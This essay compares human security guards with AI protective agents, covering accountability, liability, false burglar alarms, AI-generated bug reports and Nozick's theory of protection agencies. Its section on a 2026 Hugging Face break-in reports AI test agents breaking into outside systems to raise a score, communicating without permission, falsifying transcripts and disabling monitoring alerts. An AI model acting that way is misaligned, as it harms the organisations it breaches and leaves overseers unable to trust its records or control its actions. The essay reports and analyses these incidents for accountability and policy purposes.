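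This is a sensible way to treat AI protectors. The plumber loses the same week's wages whether a private agent or a public filter caused the freeze, so he should get the same explanation from either. But rules can be equal and still be weak. The American law that governs guards relies on private lawsuits and state legislatures, much like what some reformers have proposed for the police. A government could make the rules equal by applying this law to everyone, but the Disney case suggests victims would then find it harder to get records.

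### Clients, insurers and partner agencies

Guards also answer to people other than courts and regulators. *Private security's accountabilities within polycentric assemblages* (2022) draws on research into formal partnerships where several public and private bodies police an area together. It describes market pressure as one of several formal and informal checks, most of which come from the people guards work with rather than from legislation. If a security company treats residents badly, the police might stop sharing information with it, or the local council might refuse to recommend it for the next contract.

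The article uses the criminologist John Braithwaite's idea of horizontal or circular accountability, in which partners all watch each other. In a hierarchy, each level watches the one below, so nobody watches the top. The article concludes that mutual checks do a great deal to bring private companies into line with the public interest.

The strongest client is probably a government. Sklansky cites an estimate that 45 per cent of American local governments contracted out at least some security work by the late 1990s, up from 27 per cent a decade earlier. A city that hires guards for a housing project can write rules on searches, record-keeping and complaints into the contract. If it doesn't, residents can at least vote against the people who signed the contract.

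But many outsiders can't make a client listen. Suppose a guard wrongly forces a homeless man out of a shopping centre. The centre's managers may be pleased. Their insurer will care if he sues, but suppose only one such person in 100 sues successfully, for an average of £10,000. Each wrongful removal then costs the insurer an average of £100. If the managers think each removal brings in £150 from shoppers who prefer not to see him, they can pay a higher premium and carry on. The local police could object, but they might never hear about it, and they may rely on the centre's guards to deal with shoplifters.

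Lister and Jones draw on Shearing and Stenning's earlier description of commercial policing as having a "client-defined" mandate. People who don't pay for it may be harmed by it but have nowhere to complain. Sparrow similarly assumed, in his paper for the series *New Perspectives in Policing*, that private interests will rarely if ever match the public's completely. The market gives some protection to a shopper who can spend money elsewhere and to a resident whose council helps to fund the patrol, but almost none to the homeless man. The evidence for mutual checks comes from organised partnerships, so it has little bearing on a guard who works alone for one client.

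The plumber is somewhere in between. The agent made the old man look well protected, and its supplier may have counted the report as a fraud prevented. But the bank has reason to care, because the plumber is its customer too. A bank that kept track of false reports could stop accepting reports from careless suppliers. That would protect the plumber as long as the bank values his account, but it may not value the account of a newly arrived immigrant with £40 in it.

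### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability, and the agents were trying to get a better score, not to protect anyone. But an agent that defends computer networks needs much of the same skill, and the incident shows how the five parts of accountability work when nobody told the agents to do harm.

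Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly identified its own agents as responsible on 21 July. California Attorney General Rob Bonta notes in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI, by its own account, realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

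OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own test records. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations, two of which hadn't noticed. Those two learned of the harm only because the company that caused it checked its records. Until then, they could not have demanded an explanation from anyone.

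The records were unusually good by the standards of private security. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI along with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *METR's Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration (2026)* draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent to each other, and on about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. It estimated that its data covered slightly over 90 per cent of their activity on the main message board.

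But the agents had also tried to falsify the records. METR found false entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts. These were all small tests that were easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out that some agents had altered logs without leaving a trace.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model was therefore helping to investigate its own copies, which made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

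OpenAI did explain itself, but it set most of the terms. METR's researchers spent six days at the company. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and excluded a later attack by agents on OpenAI's systems, the company's own investigation, and its planned fixes. It could also remove any non-public information from the published version, though METR said that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing. It also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

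This was more openness than any law clearly required, and METR called it an excellent precedent. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong forum post about the report, wanted more. They thought investigators should have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and that the law should require this after serious incidents. METR has since called for deeper investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would need to run the models themselves, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data.

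A duty to explain matters most when a company doesn't want to explain. Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and cooperated constructively with his office.

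### What California wants

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, so a court may now judge the company's explanation. He claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be true, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI promised more control than it had.

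The lawsuit is also relevant to who should pay for protection. Bonta argues that people who use computers shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments by AI companies. If he wins, some of the cost of preventing attacks would move from potential victims to the companies whose agents might attack them.

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court found that each defendant committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the computing that METR used. If it found that each committed one violation for every user who received a misleading statement, and there were a million such users, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up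 any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices. Changing its practices might prevent more harm than a fine would.

None of this would necessarily compensate Hugging Face, whose investigation found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said it would not sue "at this time". A public official's lawsuit can punish a company even when the victim doesn't want to sue, but it doesn't by itself pay for the victim's losses.

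### Intent without a person

A criminal case would be harder because the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to attack Hugging Face. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken in, but the law treats the same act by an AI agent very differently.

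Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggest a way around this. One part of the Act covers people who recklessly cause damage, and a prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to test hacking models with their safeguards off while they had any connection to the internet. But that part still requires someone to have accessed the computer intentionally, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows. A prosecutor would therefore have to persuade a court either that running the test counts as intentional access or that the agents' intentions count as OpenAI's.

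The lawyers also cite a 1991 decision that upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers without further instructions. But he had released the program onto a shared network, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents contained. Ryan Calo, another law professor, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. English law may have a similar gap, since Mishcon de Reya asks in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* whether Parliament should create an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm.

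California's claims avoid most of this difficulty because they concern what OpenAI knew, promised and did. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's decision to test dangerous models without proper oversight. Calo says that in civil cases, only the first company whose agents escape can argue that nobody could have expected it.

The law seems to treat an agent differently when it is acting for someone. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that on 5 August 2026, a US appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in claiming that Perplexity's agents had broken the hacking law by covertly accessing customers' accounts. Those agents were working for human users, so the ruling is good news for a household whose agent checks its bank account without the bank's permission. It doesn't settle what the household owes a third party if the agent makes a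 mistake there.

### Paying for an agent's mistakes

The plumber's case doesn't involve hacking, so he would have to rely on ordinary civil law. Under a negligence rule, he would need to show that somebody had been careless, perhaps the supplier that trained the agent or the bank that froze his account without checking, and most of the evidence would be in their files. Under strict liability, he would only have to show that the agent's report caused his loss. Matthew Tokson, a third law professor in the eNCA article, says experts disagree about which rule should apply to companies whose agents escape and cause damage.

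Strict liability seems better for the plumber, but it could make agents too timid if it covers only outsiders. Suppose holding an honest payment costs the recipient £50 and letting a fraud through costs the user £4,000. If *p* is the chance that a payment is fraudulent, holding it prevents more harm than it causes when

4,000*p* > 50(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is more than about 1.2 per cent. A supplier that had to compensate recipients but not its own users would save money by never holding anything. One that had to compensate only its users would hold every payment with the slightest chance of fraud. It has a reason to use the right threshold only if it bears both costs.

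Freezing the plumber's account might cost him £3,000 instead of £50, which would raise the threshold for preventing one £4,000 fraud to about 43 per cent. A freeze can also protect other households, which would lower the threshold, but the supplier should still need much better evidence to freeze an account than to delay a payment.

The plumber also shouldn't have to work out who made the mistake. The old man might have told his agent to report anyone who overcharged him, or the supplier might have set it to report too readily. A law could let the plumber claim the whole loss from the supplier, which could then recover a share from the old man or the bank. A small supplier might go bankrupt after one mistake that spread to thousands of accounts, so the law could also require insurance, as it does for drivers. Insurers would then have a reason to insist on careful testing, a reason they lack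 when hardly any victims can claim.

### Names and logs

The plumber can't bring any of these claims until he knows which agent reported him. Agents could carry an identifier, like a car's number plate, that a court could use to trace an agent's principal, its supplier and the version of the model it was running. The identifier would have to be unique to each copy of the agent, since the fault might lie in one user's instructions. The agents in OpenAI's test chose their own names, but those would be of little use to a court because any agent could adopt the same name.

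A permanent public number would let shops and advertisers follow a household around the internet. Fraudsters could also use it to find households with weak agents. The issuer could avoid this by changing the number every day and keeping the list that links the numbers. The police or a court would need a good reason to see the list, and dissidents in some countries would still be right not to trust it.

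The agent also shouldn't control its own log. Boone reports that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A separate system could record each action as it happened and let the agent add entries but not change them. The log would show what the agent did and when, though it wouldn't prove that the agent's stated reasons were its real ones.

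The log of a protective agent is also a detailed record of someone's private life. The old man shouldn't have to let the plumber read the messages he sent his daughter just to explain a report about an invoice. His log could stay encrypted on his device, and an independent examiner could read only the entries about the plumber. If the supplier held the log and couldn't produce it, the court could assume that the missing entries supported the plumber's case, so that a careless supplier wouldn't save money by losing its records.

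Good records can also protect suppliers. Cohen and colleagues advise AI companies to write down who approved each reduction in safeguards and which risks they considered, because this can help answer a charge of recklessness. An engineer who has to sign such a document may also think harder about what it says, though a company could still treat it as paperwork.

### When the guardian is responsible

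If a single guardian AI did harm, the responsible system would be easy to identify, but its conduct would be much harder to judge. The guardian would hold the main record of what it did, and it might be better at giving convincing explanations than any court would be at testing them. Three researchers with thousands of pages of evidence needed an OpenAI model's help to understand OpenAI's agents. A court reviewing a guardian would need AI from a different developer and access to logs that the guardian couldn't change.

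Punishment would be difficult too. Lister and Jones describe a chain of responsibility linking British police officers to elected politicians, so that someone can lose a job or an election when the police behave badly. A guardian has no career to lose, and if a court fined the agency that ran it, taxpayers would pay, including the plumber. A named official would have to approve the guardian's powers and be at risk of losing office over how it used them.

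Switching the guardian off, the most obvious sanction, would leave the whole country unprotected, so a judge would be reluctant to order it over one frozen account, or even a thousand. The night watchman that Neyman proposed would also resist any shutdown that the major powers hadn't agreed to, so an ordinary court couldn't shut it down. Courts would need the power to reverse a national guardian's individual decisions, order compensation, and suspend one of its functions at a time.

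Even a partial suspension is a realistic threat only if another system can take over the suspended work. If the government had dismantled its old fraud filter, a court that stopped the guardian from freezing accounts would leave people exposed to fraud that same day. Keeping the old filter running would cost money, and it would catch less fraud than the guardian, but a judge could then rule against the guardian without worrying about an immediate surge in fraud.

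## Friction between public and private guards

Public and private protectors can get in each other's way even when both are trying to help. Suppose a nightclub guard sees a man steering a woman down the street. She can hardly stand and doesn't seem to know him. The street isn't part of the club, so the guard isn't sure he should step in. The last time he rang the police, nobody came for an hour, and his manager wants him back at the door. He holds the man against a wall and puts the woman in a taxi home. An officer then arrives and asks the guard why he is using force. The woman could have given a blood sample, but she has already gone.

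This incident is hypothetical, but it draws on problems described in *Keeping streets safe at night* (Cant and Makinde, 2025), a study of one city in south-east England. The researchers held focus groups with 19 police officers and four guards in summer 2023.

### From the pavement to the police

The guards were usually the first to reach a street fight, because the police had too few officers on duty at night. The guards admitted they often worked beyond the venues that employed them, and one said people had criticised him for it. Police officers sometimes had to attend incidents alone, so they welcomed the guards' help.

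A guard who deals with the immediate problem can ruin a police case. One officer said that door staff had sent people home because they looked drunk, when someone had in fact spiked their drinks. The police lost the chance to collect evidence and didn't find out about some of the victims. The guards hadn't told the police because they didn't realize they had anything to report.

The guards had also set up safety hubs for customers who felt threatened, and advertised them with posters. The police and local authorities were already advertising their own safe havens, so a frightened person had to work out which to use.

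Distrust made the handover harder. One guard complained that officers, instead of thanking him, asked why someone had been restrained. Officers need to ask, because a guard may have used force unlawfully. But a guard who expects to be questioned has less reason to call next time, and the guards in the study said that calling the police often seemed pointless.

### How police and guards see each other

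The police officers described the relationship much more positively, and one called relations with door staff "very, very good". The complaints came from only four guards at one company, but Nalla and Hummer (1999) had found a similar mismatch in *Relations Between Police Officers and Security Professionals*, a survey of 127 police officers and 109 security professionals in a Midwestern American state. The security professionals thought that police disliked working with them, but the police said otherwise.

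Nalla and Hummer blamed mistaken perceptions and poor communication for the friction. They may be right, but police officers may also be more polite in a survey than they are on the job. Comparing how quickly police respond to guards' calls and to similar calls from other people would be a better test than asking either side.

Each side also notices the other's failings more than its own. In a survey reported in Security Magazine's *How Do Police Officers View Private Security?*, nearly nine in ten officers said businesses should be more committed to sharing information with the police, but only a little over half said the police should do more to share it with businesses.

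Nalla and Hummer's *Assessing Strategies for Improving Law Enforcement/Security Relationships* (1999) surveyed 284 police officers and 236 security professionals, and found that the security professionals were more supportive of efforts to improve relations between the two groups. They probably have more to gain, because working with the police raises a guard's status, while the police risk sharing the blame if a guard behaves badly. Sparrow reports that police often complain about untrained "police wannabes" who get in the way of real police work.

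### The cost of false burglar alarms

Burglar alarms cause measurable friction between private security companies and the police. A homeowner pays a company to monitor a sensor. When the sensor goes off, the company rings the house, and if nobody gives the right code, it calls the police. Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan (2020), in *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response*, report that alarms make up 10 to 20 per cent of calls to American police, and that at least 94 per cent of these alarms are false. Each visit usually takes two officers about 20 minutes. In the early 2000s, these visits took up the equivalent of 35,000 officers a year.

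When police respond to an alarm, its owner gets most of the benefit and the public pays for the visit. Blackstone and colleagues estimate that taxpayers in Salt Lake City, Utah, used to subsidise the average alarm owner by about $43 a year, at a cost of about $8 to each household that caused no false alarms. Richer households are more likely to have alarms, so poorer people were helping to pay for richer people's protection.

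In 2000, Salt Lake City's police attended 9,439 alarms, and only 64 were genuine. For each genuine alarm, they made about 147 visits, which took nearly 100 hours of officers' time at the usual time per visit. According to the Salt Lake City Police Department's *The False Alarm Solution* (2001), officers took up to 40 minutes on average to arrive and were becoming complacent, which may make them less careful when an alarm is genuine.

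### Verified response in Salt Lake City

On 1 December 2000, the city stopped sending police to burglar alarms until somebody had confirmed signs of a break-in, a policy known as verified response. Alarm owners could check for themselves or pay a private company to send a guard, usually for $35 a visit. A guard who found signs of a break-in was supposed to avoid the intruder and call the police, who then treated the call as top priority. The city had previously allowed four free false alarms a year but now charged $50 for the first and up to $400 for the fifth. Police still went straight to panic, robbery and duress alarms, which a person has to set off.

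The policy sent most alarms to someone else, so police visits fell by 90 per cent in the first year, to 898, and had fallen to 350 by 2016. But the remaining panic and robbery alarms were just as unreliable as the others, and 98 or 99 per cent of them were false.

The Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* reports a saving of 8,482 officer hours in the first year. False alarms fell by the same number, so the department apparently counted one officer hour for each. If each alarm instead took two officers 20 minutes, the saving would be about 5,650 hours, or roughly the work of three full-time officers.

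Officers took about 12 minutes after dispatch to reach a top-priority call in 2000, but only five and a half in 2002. Blackstone and colleagues think verified response was an important reason, but it probably wasn't the main one. The city cut its patrol officers from 239 to 198 in 2001, which removed far more officer time than the policy saved. Response times fell by less than a minute that year, then halved the next. The researchers suggest that the department needed time to adapt, though they also note that the state of the roads improved.

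Using a synthetic control, as the Oakland study did, they also estimate that the policy was associated with 560 fewer burglaries a year, a fall of 26 per cent. Salt Lake City averaged about 2,070 burglaries a year from 2001 to 2016, only 4 per cent fewer than in 2000, so the estimate assumes that burglaries would otherwise have risen by about a fifth. *Verified Response Law Isn't Working*, an industry column in SecurityInfoWatch, notes that the city's property crime rose slightly between 2000 and 2005 while it fell in the rest of the country. Blackstone and colleagues don't claim to have proved causation, and the safer conclusion is that the policy saved police time without an obvious lasting rise in burglary.

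Results elsewhere depended on how firmly cities applied the policy. Broomfield, Colorado, rarely fined anyone and let officers respond to unverified alarms when they weren't busy. Los Angeles chose penalties instead of verification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Burglar Alarm Policy Cuts Calls, Officials Say, but False Alarms Persist*.

| City | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Salt Lake City | Verification, with fines from the first false alarm | 92% fewer false alarms after two years |
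| Milwaukee | Verification | 97% fewer after two years |
| Dallas | Verification | 45% fewer after one year |
| Broomfield | Verification, loosely applied | 7% fewer after two years |
| Los Angeles | Penalties for two false alarms a year | 21% fewer alarm calls, but 96% of those attended still false |

### When checking delays help

The obvious objection to verified response is that a burglary victim has to wait while somebody checks the alarm. Dallas gave up the policy in September 2007 for this sort of reason. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Dallas Repeals Verified Response Policy* (2007), the council voted 11 to 4 for repeal, against the police chief's advice, and most members argued that police, rather than business owners or guards, should answer alarms. The trade magazine SDM reports that several owners had gone to check their alarms and found real break-ins. One shot and critically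 injured an alleged burglar.

The delay from verification depends on what it replaces. Blackstone and colleagues say private guards typically arrive within 6 to 15 minutes. In Southern California, police took an average of two and a half hours to reach an unverified alarm, while a guard could arrive in 15 minutes and the police could follow within another 10. Owners who pay for a guard may therefore get help much sooner, but others have to go in person, find a neighbour or do without.

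Salt Lake City's figures don't show how many people waited longer. The number of genuine alarms in the police records fell from 64 to 5 in a year, probably because the police began recording verified break-ins as burglaries instead of alarms.

Keefer (2024), in *Some Cities Are Requiring Alarm Verification for Response*, counts 19 American police agencies that have adopted the policy and 11 that tried and dropped it. Keefer works for an alarm industry coalition that campaigns against verification. The industry has a commercial reason to object, since new alarm permits in Salt Lake City fell by 62 per cent. But the reversals also followed complaints from residents, who may not have known how slowly police used to arrive.

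Seattle, the nineteenth agency on Keefer's list, has found a way to shorten the wait. The Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms* explains that officers will respond to live video or audio of a break-in, so nobody has to drive there first. They still respond to panic alarms. According to the City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring*, the city charges alarm companies $115 for a false burglar alarm and $230 for a false panic alarm. The higher charge presumably discourages people from using the panic button to avoid the need for evidence.

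Rules about paperwork are harder to defend. CBS News reported in *Expired alarm permit leads to no police response during Sacramento restaurant burglary* (2026) that burglars broke into a restaurant in November 2026 and set off its alarm, but no police came because the alarm permit had expired. An expired permit is a reason to bill the owner, but it has no bearing on whether a burglary is happening.

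### What has improved cooperation

Cant and Makinde recommend joint training, formal lines of communication and a clearer agreement about who does what. The guards had only six days of training, and neither they nor the police had much training specifically on violence against women. Joint training could teach guards to recognise a spiked drink and keep the victim there until the police arrive. But the study didn't test it, and one officer pointed out that police "aren't trained to train". The researchers also think that appointing officers to work with door staff, as some British forces have done, builds stronger relationships.

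Security Systems News' *One false alarm every four years* reports that police and alarm companies in Sandy City, Utah, had met for breakfast once a month since the mid-1980s. False alarms kept falling even as more people bought alarms. Nobody compared the town with similar ones that held no meetings, so better equipment may explain part of the decline, but a monthly breakfast would cost little to try.

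The evidence for shared technology is indirect because the New Orleans study measured the overall effect of the French Quarter patrols, not the effect of the app that directed them. The Salt Lake City comparison is a more direct test of dividing the work, despite its problems.

Sharing information can also go wrong when it depends on personal favours. Sparrow quotes an insurance executive who liked to hire former police officers because their friends in the force could get information that the company couldn't. Joint databases would need a record of each search and the reason for it.

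### Machine-written bug reports

AI has created a version of the false-alarm problem for software maintainers, the people who look after programs and fix their flaws. Many have little funding and maintain open-source software, which anyone can use and inspect. One of the best-known examples is curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations.

curl used to pay people who found security flaws. According to Bugcrowd's *How lazy hacking killed cURL's bug bounty*, it spent $86,000 over six years on a scheme that found 78 of them. In the first 21 days of 2026, it received 20 reports, including seven within 16 hours, and none described a real security flaw. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, shows one AI-written report about a function that didn't exist, complete with an invented crash. Stenberg, who founded curl, stopped the payments at the end of January.

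The reports then got better, but the overload continued. Stenberg says this "high quality chaos" began around March. AI tools had become good at finding bugs but were still poor at judging which ones an attacker could exploit. People using the same tools also reported the same bugs separately. Each report took hours or days to assess, and the better ones took longer because nobody could dismiss them at a glance.

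The comparison with burglar alarms begins to fail here. The police would gladly answer every alarm if all of them were genuine, but a maintainer could receive a hundred accurate reports in a week and not have time to deal with them.

Larger organisations have had trouble too. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products after invalid AI submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. This protected the reviewers but also closed that route to people who had found real flaws. A Linux Foundation survey covered in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) found that maintainers of large projects now rank burnout as their top concern. As with burglar alarms, checking a bad report takes much more work than sending one.

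### Defenders who look like attackers

Protectors can also mistake each other for the threat. Sparrow gives police chiefs a training exercise in which an armed neighbourhood patrol stops and questions black schoolchildren passing through a mostly white area. The patrol thinks it is preventing burglaries. The children's own neighbourhood also has an armed patrol, which considers escorting them to school. If the two patrols met, each could see the other as the danger it was there to prevent.

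AI agents could get into the same position much faster. For example, a hospital's defensive agent might test a supplier's server for a newly discovered flaw. The supplier's agent could mistake the test for the start of an attack, block the hospital and warn other companies. The hospital's agent, no longer able to reach the server, could then conclude that a hacker has taken it over and send out a warning about the supplier.

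If each mistaken warning causes *k* further warnings on average, and *k* is less than 1, one mistake leads to a total of

1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

warnings. That is 2 warnings when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If *k* reaches 1, the warnings can keep spreading until something stops them. Agents can keep *k* low by checking a warning before they pass it on, and by not counting ten copies of the same warning as ten pieces of evidence.

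A similar confusion arose in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, although that case didn't involve protective agents. Amazon treated agents working for its own customers as intruders, and a bank could likewise block an agent checking its owner's account for fraud.

Safeguards inside AI models can also obstruct defenders, which is why OpenAI gives verified security workers fuller access. But this verification could fail in the same way as the Sacramento alarm permit. Suppose a hospital came under attack on a Sunday and its only technician had let her verification lapse. Giving her brief emergency access and reviewing a full log on Monday would be safer than refusing her.

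### Which alarm remedies carry over

Verification carries over best, provided the sender does most of the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. The companies paid for the checking, much as Salt Lake City's alarm owners now pay for a guard.

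Their title is a request for fixes, but Stenberg says fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick and the slow part is working out whether it matters. For curl, a reliable assessment might therefore save more time than a patch. The maintainer also needs evidence that the sender can't invent, such as a test that makes the program fail on the maintainer's own computer. Since 2012, British police have similarly required confirmation of burglar alarms, for example from a second sensor that detects movement inside the building.

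Fees could discourage people from sending reports they haven't checked. curl's figures imply an average payment of about $1,100 for each confirmed flaw. Someone whose reports were right 1 per cent of the time would earn an average of $11 per report, and would keep sending them if they cost pennies to generate. If curl had also required a $20 deposit, refunded only for genuine flaws, that person would lose nearly $9 per report, while someone who was right half the time would still make about $540. But a deposit might also deter a student who had found one serious flaw and wasn't sure about it. Charging the company that makes the AI tool, as Seattle charges alarm companies, would avoid this and give the company a reason to improve its product.

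Giving priority to reliable senders is also promising. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that police in Sandy Springs, Georgia, took an average of 40 minutes to reach ordinary burglar alarms but were much more likely to hurry to verified ones. The operator of a public fraud filter could likewise act first on warnings from household agents with a record of accurate warnings. It would have to keep a separate record for each version of an agent, since one bad update could make a million reliable agents unreliable at once. Warnings from new senders should rank last, but the operator should still check some of them, because otherwise new senders could never build a record.

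None of these remedies deals with duplicate reports. Maintainers could let AI tools check a new finding against a private list of known flaws before sending it. But that list would be extremely valuable to attackers, so the check should reveal only whether there is a match.

Private agents would also need an equivalent of the panic button, for attacks that can't wait for a check. Salt Lake City's police could answer panic and robbery alarms, even though they were nearly always false, because there were only a few hundred a year. A faulty AI agent could send that many in a second, so the operator would have to limit how often each agent could use its panic button.

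## Who should direct several protectors

Suppose criminals steal 2,400 patient records from a dental clinic and start selling them from a rented server, 100 an hour. The clinic's private agent finds the server and a way to disable it. But a public cyber-defence system has been secretly watching the same server for evidence and would leave it running for another 24 hours, by which time it may have identified the criminals and their other victims.

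Disconnecting the clinic's own computers wouldn't help, because the records have already gone. Suppose the clinic must pay £20 in compensation for each record sold, so that waiting a day costs it £48,000. If the evidence has a 30 per cent chance of preventing £500,000 of later fraud, it is worth £150,000 on average. On these figures the server should stay on, but the clinic would pay for a benefit that goes mostly to strangers.

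Some libertarians would leave such disputes to a market in protection. The criminologists Les Johnston and Clifford Shearing would rely on a network in which the state is one of several sources of security. Ian Loader and Neil Walker would give a democratic state the final decision.

### From competing agencies to a minimal state

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagined people who have rights but no government to enforce them. Neighbours would first agree to defend each other, but they would soon tire of being on call for every quarrelsome or paranoid member and hire professionals. Several protection agencies would then compete in the same area and sell more elaborate protection to people who paid more.

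Sooner or later, one agency will try to punish someone whom another agency is defending. If they fight and the same agency keeps winning, the loser's customers will switch to it. If each agency wins near its own base, they will have separate territories. If they are evenly matched, they will grow tired of fighting and agree to obey a common court of appeal. Nozick concluded that in every case, nearly everyone in an area would come under one system, which he called the dominant protective association.

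Most markets don't end this way, because a second-best product such as a car is still useful. But second-best protection may be worth little against someone who has the best. As more people buy the best protection, the alternatives lose value and their customers leave.

The dominant association is not yet a state, because it protects only people who pay, and some people, called independents, still enforce their own rights. Nozick argued that nobody may punish a person without first checking properly that the person is guilty, even if the person turns out to be guilty. The association can therefore stop independents from using unreliable methods against its clients. Everyone has the same right to resist unreliable justice, but only the strongest agency can enforce that right against all the others. Nozick called the result an ultraminimal state, which has a monopoly on force, apart from immediate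 self-defence, but still protects only those who pay.

The move to a minimal state comes from a duty to compensate. Independents who are banned from punishing anyone can't deter the association's clients from harming them. The clients benefit from the ban, so they owe the independents compensation, and protection is usually the cheapest kind. They don't have to cover its whole cost. Nozick compared this with banning an epileptic from driving, where those who impose the ban owe him only the extra cost of taking taxis over running a car. If an independent used to spend £200 a year on defending himself and a protection policy costs £900, he is due at most £700. The association must pay more if his self-defence took only time and he can't afford the policy.

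The minimal state is supposed to protect everyone, but Nozick's argument shows only that the association owes independents protection against its own clients, not against other independents. Nozick also likened the minimal state to an ultraminimal one with tax-funded vouchers for protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* treats that wording as a mistake, because the state he defends doesn't tax anyone.

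In Nozick's terms, the public system is the dominant association and the clinic is an independent. The system may forbid the clinic's agent to disable the server on suspicion, particularly since the company that owns it may know nothing about the criminals. But the system then owes the clinic something for the £48,000 the clinic loses by waiting. People who reject Nozick's starting point could still accept this, since a guardian AI that stops people from defending themselves ought to defend them or pay for the damage.

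An anarchist can object that a peaceful competitor has a right not to be shut down, whatever compensation it is offered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick lets the association override rights in this argument if it pays compensation, but treats property rights much more strictly later in the book. It also raises the simpler problem that agencies sharing a court of appeal might keep competing over prices and services indefinitely, so that no single state emerged.

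### Whether the competition can last

In *Anarchy and Efficient Law* (1996), the economist David Friedman argues that private protection agencies would avoid fighting because it is expensive. Any two that expected disputes would agree in advance on a private court and the rules it should use. Different pairs could choose different courts. A religious group that forbade oaths could have its agency negotiate a trial procedure without them.

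A strong agency might want to break these contracts and demand better terms. Friedman compares them with national borders, which don't move half a mile whenever one country gets a little richer. Both sides would lose from reopening the terms, and other agencies would want to discourage it. If the market grew out of an existing state, that state's laws could serve as the first terms.

Friedman also identifies a weakness that would matter a great deal to the clinic. When two agencies negotiate, they consider only their own customers. Suppose the customers of a private agency watching the server would get only a fifth of the benefit from the evidence, or £30,000. The agency won't pay the clinic £48,000 to wait, so the clinic's agent disables the server. That saves the clinic £48,000 but costs everyone together £150,000. Friedman's example is intellectual property, where two agencies have little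 reason to consider how encouraging new inventions benefits other people.

Tyler Cowen, another economist, doubts that the competition would survive. His *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* describes protection as a network industry, in which a company can't attract customers unless it cooperates with its rivals. Shoppers don't need supermarkets to cooperate with each other, but nobody wants a protector whose decisions the other protectors ignore. Agencies must be able to act together against an outlaw agency, such as one that promises never to hand over its guilty customers. They could use the same power against an honest agency that charged less, then divide up the territory and start collecting taxes. Having hundreds of agencies wouldn't prevent this if they all answered to a few final courts.

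The economist Bryan Caplan replied that the two kinds of punishment depend on different motives. In *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, Caplan (1993) points out that a company avoids outlaws for its own safety, but loses business if it refuses to deal with an honest, cheap rival, so somebody would have to force it to join that boycott. Caplan and Stringham (2003) build their case on this difference in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, arguing that cooperation to settle disputes enforces itself, whereas a cartel's members always have a reason to cheat.

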